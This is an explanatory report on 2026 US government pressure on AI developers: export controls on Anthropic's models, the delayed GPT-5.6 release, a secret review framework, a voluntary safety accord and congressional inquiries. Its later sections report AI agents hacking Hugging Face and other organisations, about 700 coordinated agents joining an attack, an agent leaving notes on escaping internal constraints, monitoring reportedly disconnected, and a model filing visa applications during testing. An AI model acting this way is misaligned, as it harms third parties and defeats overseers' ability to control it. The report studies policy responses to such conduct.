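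The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world without an individual licence. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

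Lutnick's letter allowed sales to Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the ban covered its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users of both models, while its older models stayed available. With the letter, officials got what they had requested without success. Anthropic obeyed but objected that the same standard would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

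### Was the weakness the real reason?

Amazon's report may have triggered the controls without being their main cause. If the Washington Post is right that the NSA already wanted emergency controls, some officials were looking for a way to restrict Anthropic's models before Fable was public. Officials also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company, and the evidence for it is not public.

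Others suspected the directive was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, who worked briefly on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether it was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon's case. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the controls by advertising how dangerous its product was (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

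Revenge does not explain the timing very well, though it is hard to rule out. Officials had let Anthropic launch Fable three days earlier and had approved most of the Mythos user list. Two weeks later, they also put limits on OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House. The earlier conflict may still have made officials quicker to see Amodei's objections as a lack of seriousness.

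### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan, and officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can build such safeguards.

The government first relaxed the controls on June 26, when a new letter from Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to its own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable stayed offline. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He kept the right to change the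 list at any time and the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) the company also made four commitments:

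- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work alongside them.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards, and show them its reports on misuse before publication.
- It will set up teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, and provide computing power for government tests.
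- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic conceded less than these commitments suggest, because it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years and said the list combined existing work with new proposals. The dedicated research teams and computing power appear to be new. Anthropic did not promise in the post to wait for permission before a release. But Commerce kept the power to restrict access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), so Anthropic had good reason to ask first.

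The new filter is strong evidence that the pressure changed Anthropic's behaviour. The company said that many less capable models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do, and that the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. By its own account, there was little safety reason to rush out a fix. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic still built it within three weeks, while the government was keeping the company's best model off the market.

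The planned share sale was another reason to settle. Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility from the administration, or the risk that officials might turn the company's models off again, could hurt the offering.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its release. On June 24 Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

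OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) uses softer wording, saying that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

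In the same post, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. The company described its cooperation as a short-term step and the "strongest path" to a wide release within weeks.

Commerce Department testers then examined the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on July 9. A White House official disputed that account, saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

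The request almost certainly changed the launch. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. OpenAI had little to gain by telling customers that the government had delayed its new product, and the 13-day delay set it back in the competition to have the best model.

OpenAI's post also gives a second reason for releasing the model in stages. The company wrote that tests cannot capture every way people might misuse a model, and that GPT-5.6 was a large step forward. OpenAI might therefore have staggered the release on its own, but that would not explain why it gave officials a say over individual customers.

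Sacks defended the controls on Fable. Two weeks later, after the request to OpenAI, he warned that the country would deviate "at our peril" from Trump's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors. Others wanted the government involved, but with clear rules.

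### Who chooses the early users

In July the White House sought more control over the stage between government testing and public release. Anthropic had chosen the partners for its Glasswing programme itself, with some official input, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists. That claim relies on a CNBC report with two unnamed sources. The White House said participation was voluntary.

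Approval would run through a new programme, Gold Eagle. It would create a central government body with authority to decide which partners get early access to new models, according to Quartz (2026), also citing CNBC. The June order had only described developers collaborating with the government to choose partners. If CNBC's sources are right, officials had gained a veto over that choice within seven weeks.

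A bank that gets a model like Mythos a month before its rivals can find and fix flaws in its own systems sooner, and a security company with early access can sell better services. Whoever decides who gets early access can therefore reward or punish companies that have never built an AI model. Foreign users also depend on these decisions. Anthropic had planned to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, and after the June controls it coordinated that expansion with Washington.

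Google also gave the government early access to a model that month. It said on July 21 that officials had received 3.5 Flash Cyber before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’*). There is no report that officials threatened Google or delayed the model. Google had already agreed to government testing in May, so the early access could be routine cooperation, but the company had also just seen what happened to Anthropic.

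### The framework that nobody outside could read

The voluntary framework was due by August 1. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

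The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders could not see which models it covered, how capable a model had to be, or who counted as a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling". Keeping the hacking tests secret is defensible, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and attackers could learn what officials fear most. It is harder to see why the list of steps, deadlines and responsible officials has to be secret.

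Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to volunteer. Companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the process, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The June order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, but a small company would have to approach the government without knowing what obligations might follow.

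One leaked detail was that officials planned to review only "closed" models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. That covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and Nvidia develop open models, which anyone can download, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Meta could therefore agree to the framework in August with little effect on its open models.

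### Keeping models from British testers

In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which cites a Politico report of September 24. Officials wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. They also gave a simpler reason, quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026): "Because they're American companies".

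Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which relies on Politico, reports that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1 after the request. In June, Anthropic had cited the institute's tests as evidence that Fable was safe.

The timing of the request is a little uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already declined to submit another model to the institute within the previous month. Either officials had asked earlier than the press knew, or Anthropic had its own reasons to share less, in which case the request cannot explain the whole change.

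The companies had complied with the request, but the administration dropped it within about three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that developers could again give the institute early access. Butcher (2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

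### What each company did

| Company | What officials wanted in 2026 | What the company did | Kind of reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos | Cut it off quickly, according to a source close to the company | Granted a request |
| Anthropic | Withdraw Fable 5 on June 12 | Asked for time and information; left it online | Refused a request |
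| Anthropic | Give no foreign national the two models without a licence | Cut off all users that night | Obeyed an order |
| Anthropic | Fix the weakness and cooperate more closely | Added a filter and made four commitments | Granted requests while an order was in force |
| OpenAI | Limit the first release of GPT-5.6 | Released it to about 20 companies and objected publicly | Granted a request |
| Google | Share advanced models early | Gave officials 3.5 Flash Cyber before release | Granted a general request |
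| Microsoft and xAI | Let Commerce test their models | Signed agreements in May | Granted a request |
| Companies briefed in August, including Meta | Accept the unpublished framework | Agreed | Granted a request |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Hold new models back from British testers | Raised no reported objection; Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5.1 | Apparently granted a request |

Anthropic's refusal on June 12 lasted a few hours and ended in an order that cost the company more than two weeks of sales of its newest model.

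### Is this licensing in all but name?

Critics on both the left and the right say the Trump administration is in effect licensing new AI models. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that Trump's team was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the most detailed argument. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the steps together mean the executive branch now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them.

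The administration answers that testing and meetings are voluntary and that companies decide when to release their models. Officials also say that models as capable as Mythos are a real security problem, whatever people call the process.

Under a licensing system, the law forbids an activity without permission, an official can refuse permission, and anyone who goes ahead anyway faces a penalty. The directive of June 12 met all three conditions. It used the word "licence", gave the decision to Commerce and threatened criminal penalties. It formally covered only foreign nationals, but it took both models away from everyone. Calling it licensing is therefore accurate for those 18 days, and the disclaimer in the June order did not apply because Commerce was using a different law.

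GPT-5.6 is a closer case. No law barred OpenAI from releasing it, and officials announced no penalty. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had declined a request to withdraw a model and received an order within hours, so OpenAI had good reason to think the same could happen to it. One person familiar with the Fable directive predicted to Axios that companies would "not screw with the White House". An administration official said that any model at Mythos's level or above "would need to go through the administration", which suggests the scheme was not purely voluntary.

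Nobody had openly threatened OpenAI with a ban, but the company could plausibly have complied even if it thought one unlikely. Compliance delayed its broad launch by 13 days, while Anthropic's models were offline for about 18. By a rough calculation, if every lost day did equal harm and nothing else mattered, OpenAI should have complied only if it thought the chance of an 18-day ban was above 72 percent (13 divided by 18). A lower chance could have been enough, because a ban would probably hurt more than a delay of the same length, as customers would already be relying on the model. A ban could also last much longer than 18 days, and it would damage relations with officials who control other decisions.

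OpenAI also seems to have cooperated partly by choice. It had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable directive, according to Axios, and it already thought it might have to stagger the launch. So fear of an export ban cannot fully explain its cooperation. That fear probably did more to make OpenAI accept the terms it hadn't expected, especially approval of individual customers.

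The later requests look less like licensing. The framework covers only closed models, and it is not publicly known whether a company that declines a review would face a penalty. The British request limited who could test a model but did not restrict its sale to the public. Google released at least one model after early access without any reported dispute. If this is a licensing system, it has large gaps and leaves much to officials' case-by-case judgment.

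The word "licensing" also makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, knows who decides and can challenge a refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic could not be sure which part of government was in charge because, as KEYT pointed out, the White House made the request to OpenAI while Commerce sent the order to Anthropic. A formal system would have more formal requirements but would be easier to plan around. That is one reason Anthropic, which opposed the June directive, wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe models through a transparent process.

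Security concerns could justify these measures even if they were not voluntary. Anthropic itself withheld Mythos from the public because of its abilities, and a government can reasonably want to patch its own systems before such a tool spreads. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Security incidents over the summer strengthened the government's case. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic then reported three similar incidents, according to Forlini.

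The case for the Fable directive in particular is weaker. Anthropic found that older and cheaper models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the results in Amazon's report. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Officials had found the old safeguards inadequate on June 12, but Anthropic says that Commerce's own testers found both the old and the new ones "extraordinarily strong".

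Officials could reply that a weakness in Fable's safeguards matters more than one in GPT-5.5's, because the model behind Fable's safeguards is more dangerous. A technique that produced only modest results when Amazon used it might produce more harmful ones when someone else does. This is a good reason to pause a release for a few days while experts check, but a less convincing one for an order issued the day after the first warning, with no end date and no stated grounds.

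The exemption for open models is also hard to defend on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall an open one once people have downloaded it. Open models also may not be weak enough at hacking to justify the exemption. Many Chinese models are open, and two security evaluations found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity, according to Axios. A review of American closed models would slow some of the companies that cooperate with Washington without affecting Chinese developers of open models.

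Only a refusal could show whether the scheme is as voluntary as the White House says. If a developer declined a request to delay a powerful model, released it on schedule and suffered no consequences, the White House's claim would look much more credible. No company publicly known to have received such a request since June 12 has refused.

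## What have the companies promised the White House, and have they kept their word?

AI companies have made two sets of public safety promises to the White House, one to Biden in 2023 and one to Trump in September 2026. Researchers who checked the first set found public evidence that the average company had done about half of what it promised. Nobody can judge the second set yet, because its first deadlines fall on December 31, 2026.

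### What the companies promised Biden

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI, which Musk had only just founded, was not among them. The companies promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outside experts;
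- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect the weights of unreleased models;
- reward outsiders who find flaws;
- help people recognise audio and images made by AI;
- publish what their models can and cannot do, and how they tested them;
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand the technology.

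The July commitments covered only models more powerful than the best ones then available, such as GPT-4, so a company that released a weaker model had promised nothing about it. For the September group, the White House changed the commitments to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but the commitments were separate from it and nobody cancelled them. Congress has not replaced them with a law, so they still apply by their own terms.

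### How many of the promises did they keep?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive check of whether companies had kept their word. They broke the eight commitments into 30 specific actions and looked for evidence of each in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned one point for each action it had documented. Two researchers scored all 16 companies separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

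The average score was 53 percent, or 16 actions out of 30. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple did worst with 13 percent, or four actions, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Protecting model weights was the weakest area, and at least ten of the 16 companies earned no points for it. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, apparently because the first figure counts Palantir as failing every test and the second counts it as passing them all.

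Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the Commerce Department's testing office. Google and Microsoft had also promised to share such information but received no point for it. They signed testing agreements in May 2026, almost three years after the promise, when the White House was considering compulsory reviews of new models. The timing suggests the later pressure influenced them more than the promise had, although they may have shared information privately before then.

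A company could have kept its word and still scored low, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company would score zero for a strict programme against insider theft if it kept the programme secret, which it might do for good security reasons.

Some scores are also too generous. Half of the companies made no audio or image models but still got full marks for labelling such content. That was worth four points, as many as Apple earned in total. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

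The study can't show that the promises changed what the companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the early signers' practices already matched the commitments. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but each had a commercial reason to do so anyway.

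Wang and colleagues recommended that future promises specify what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's business, and require companies to publish evidence, perhaps in a report after six months. These recommendations are a useful standard for judging the companies' promises to Trump.

### The accord with Trump

Six companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026, the day of a lunch with Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The signatories were Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

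The accord is one page long and has four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes as layers of control:

1. *Internal controls.* Each company will monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they behave as their developers intend), and will keep them from hacking into other systems.
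2. *Internal monitoring.* Staff inside the company will oversee these controls and have enough authority to do so.
3. *Independent audit.* An outside auditor will assess whether the controls work.
4. *Board oversight.* A committee of the company's directors will review the findings of the internal and external auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution". But a court cannot enforce a moral obligation, and according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no other way to enforce this one. The September text also had no deadlines.

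The text leaves room for legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump seemed in no hurry to codify them. On the day of the signing he promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes.

Zuckerberg came up with the accord, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He had discussed the idea with Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before. He then circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support for it among the other guests, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text before the lunch.

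If these accounts are right, the companies were acting more in anticipation of government demands than in response to them. They were under pressure because their models had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer and voters in both parties were fighting new data centres. But no official is known to have demanded the accord's four steps before Zuckerberg proposed them.

A company that helps write its own promise can include things it already does. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the signers had already taken or promised some of the steps in some form. OpenAI's board, for instance, has had a safety committee since 2024. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do.

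Commentators on the accord disagreed mostly over how far companies can police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but said it left questions unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

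Self-policing works best when a company's mistakes hurt the company itself. A developer whose model deletes a customer's files will probably lose the customer, so it has a good reason to prevent this. It has less reason to prevent harm to strangers, such as a company that its model hacks during a test. A careful developer may also lose business to a faster rival, which is Pascal's point about the race. An accord can help, because a developer risks losing less business by being careful if its rivals are equally careful. But each company would need to see that the others were keeping their promises, and the September text did not require them to publish anything.

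### Who signed, and who did not

| Company | 2023 commitments | Score to the end of 2024 | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in July 2023 | 83% | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed in July 2023 | 80% | Signed |
| Google | Signed in July 2023 | 77% | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed in July 2023 | 73% | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed in July 2023 | 67% | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed in July 2023 | 67% | Signed |
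| Nvidia | Signed in September 2023 | 50% | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Not scored | Signed |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. It is unclear why.

They may have thought the accord was meant for companies whose main business is frontier models, though Nvidia earns most of its money from chips and still signed, and both Microsoft and Amazon had accepted Biden's commitments. Microsoft also does not seem to object to voluntary promises in general. In December it signed the Dumfries House Principles, a British-led set of ten principles for responsible AI, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

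Perhaps they disliked something in the text or wanted more time. The draft was at most about a week old, and a company's lawyers would want to carefully read a promise to let outsiders audit its controls. The British principles took two months to negotiate.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said at the signing that he would name someone to oversee the accord. Five days later, on October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), whose members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

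Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. There are three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC);
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memo calling it a security risk;
- Scott Kupor, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends around February 12, 2027. The group also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use technology, and the control of models and accountability for them.

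Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the working group on the accord. Michael is building a system that companies will use to warn the government about breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### The visa applications

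Before the SI Force had a charter, it told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It was responding to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications to the US government while still being tested, according to a State Department spokesman. The group's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

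The warning resembles an order, but a task force cannot create a legal duty just by announcing it. Its members do have strong powers under existing laws, and after the June export directive against Anthropic, companies had reason to take the warning seriously even though it stated no penalty.

The instruction also goes beyond what the companies had promised. The September accord has no commitment to report incidents to the government. Anthropic had agreed in June to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, but that promise concerned people misusing a model. The visa applications were something a model did during testing. The instruction covers the model's own conduct and applies to every developer.

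It is hard to tell whether companies are complying. If they report incidents privately, the public can't see the reports or what is missing from them. A rise in reported incidents could mean that models are behaving worse or that companies are being more honest. It would help if the government published how many reports it received, how serious the incidents were and how many days each company took to notify it. Officials could also compare the reports with incidents that they or the victims had discovered independently. The more of those incidents a company had reported, the stronger its claim to be complying would be.

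"Rogue behaviour" also needs a definition. A model that submits a visa application to a government website has plainly gone outside its test. Reading a file the model was not told to open is similar, but may happen thousands of times a day. If companies report every such event, the serious ones could be hard to find, but if each company sets its own threshold, their numbers won't be comparable.

### The deadlines agreed in December

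On December 3 the leaders of the SI Force met representatives of all six signers and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. The commitments remain voluntary, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What would be good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who leads the team, whom that person reports to, and whether the team can stop a release |
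| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, its other business with the company, and what it may inspect |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A published plan with dates and a test for each control |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The text of the standards, and a case in which they changed a decision |
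| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | The members' names and ties to the company, the date of the meeting, and what they decided |

The White House says the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). That wording would cover both the visa applications and the summer's hacking incidents.

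These dates make the accord more precise, since anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. But a company could meet every deadline without making its models much safer. Suppose Tamarack, the hypothetical developer, hires an accounting firm on December 30 to confirm that it has a written safety policy. Tamarack has hired an external auditor on time, but the audit won't show whether its models break into other systems. A serious audit would let technical experts choose their own tests, run them on unreleased models and read the logs of what those models did.

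The auditors also have no deadline, and nobody is required to publish their findings. By comparison, companies listed on American stock exchanges must include their financial auditor's opinion in their annual report, and the auditor can be penalized for careless work. An AI developer could receive a damning audit and still be keeping its promises, as long as a board committee had read it.

The internal team needs real authority. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, OpenAI ignored concerns that its employees raised about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. A team that can only write warnings might not have prevented the hack. The clearest sign that a team has authority would be that it delayed a release over the sales staff's objections.

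For the board meeting, the companies promised only to "aim" for January 31, so a company that misses the date has not strictly broken its word. OpenAI can probably use its existing safety committee, but a founder-controlled company such as Meta may find it harder to show that a committee is independent, because Zuckerberg holds most of the votes that elect the directors.

Some of this evidence may go only to the SI Force. Outsiders, like Wang and colleagues before them, would then be unable to tell a broken promise from one kept in secret. A White House statement that all six companies had complied would be weak evidence, since both the White House and the companies want the accord to look like a success. A statement in a securities filing would be stronger evidence, and Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, will have to be careful about what it tells investors.

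Even full compliance would not show that the accord changed anything, because a company could have announced in December a safety team and an auditor it already had in September. An investigator would need to know what each company had in September. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, offer a rough comparison. If they also appoint outside auditors by the end of January, the signers might well have done so without the accord. If they do not, the accord is a more likely cause, although the two companies differ from the signers in other ways.

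### Subpoenas as well as promises

News of an FTC inquiry came out on September 30, the day after the companies signed the accord. By mid-October the agency had confirmed the inquiry and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks their products pose to consumers, according to 710 WOR's *Feds Subpoena AI Firms Over Safety Concerns* (2026), which draws on Reuters and Axios. The inquiry followed several incidents in which AI agents accessed data without authorisation, including hacks of US government websites. The FTC is gathering evidence for possible litigation and plans to make senior executives testify.

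OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC, though it has little choice but to cooperate. Documents and testimony from this inquiry could reveal far more than anything the companies publish under the accord, but the FTC keeps most of what it collects confidential unless it brings a case.

The FTC might be able to enforce some of the promises. The agency can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice if the promise misled consumers about something important to them. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' privacy, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting settlement.

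A similar case over the accord would be harder to win. The companies made their promises to the president, not to customers, and most of the wording is too vague for a breach to be clear. The FTC would have a better case if a company falsely advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models. The legal risk of breaking the promises therefore grows as they become more precise and as companies use them more in marketing.

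The inquiry could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. Ferguson chairs the FTC and is a vice chair of the SI Force, so a company that promptly tells the SI Force about a rogue model may worry that it is giving evidence to the agency that could sue it. American aviation deals with this problem by having pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. The SI Force has not announced any such protection for AI companies.

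Private lawsuits add to this worry. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, arguing that the model's autonomy does not excuse the company. The plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for the same incident reports that the SI Force wants. A company's own lawyers might therefore advise it to report as little as the government will accept, particularly while reporting remains voluntary.

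## How have the companies answered letters, hearings and investigations from Congress?

Members of the House minority asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents seven weeks before the FTC's inquiry became public. Both companies replied, but neither released the logs that the members wanted, and the members could not force them to. Inquiries led by the majority may have had more effect, especially on children's use of chatbots, though the companies also faced lawsuits and pressure from state officials on that subject.

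### The letters of August 10, 2026

Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters that day, to OpenAI, Anthropic and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The two company letters carried 51 signatures in total, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatures came from 29 members, all Democrats, because all 22 who signed the Anthropic letter also signed the OpenAI letter.

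The letter to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) had 23 questions and a deadline of August 24. The members wanted OpenAI to release its logs of the attack on Hugging Face and say when it first learned of the attack. They asked how often in the past year a model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and whether any model had disabled the company's monitoring. One question concerned a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how other agents could escape OpenAI's internal constraints. The members also asked OpenAI to commit to preventing any recurrence, which no developer could honestly guarantee.

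The letter to Anthropic, also published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), had 17 questions and the same deadline. Three Claude models had broken into three organisations, the earliest in April, after a misunderstanding with a testing contractor called Irregular left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic described these as operational failures rather than alignment failures because, it said, the models had believed the internet access was simulated. The letter challenged that explanation by citing Anthropic's own finding that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour. It asked whether Anthropic had tested the models' supposed belief in any other way.

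Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Johnson to schedule hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They asked him because minority members cannot convene a hearing or compel a witness (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*). Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting very productive and described a "light touch" framework for AI. Three days before the letters, Trump had complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business" (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). Republican leaders therefore had little reason to schedule the hearings.

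### What OpenAI and Anthropic sent back

Anthropic replied on August 24, the deadline, and OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. On September 2, Rep. Greg Casar called both replies insufficient and gave the companies until September 15 to answer in full, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

OpenAI mostly referred the members to material that was already public, including a conference presentation, a blog post and an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. In his second letter to Altman, Casar (2026) objected that the investigators had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. He listed nine matters OpenAI had left unanswered. For example, it had not counted the times its models reached the internet without permission,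 and it had neither confirmed nor denied reports that its monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests.

The public reports were still fairly damaging. According to Casar's letter, about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board on OpenAI's infrastructure, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests continued.

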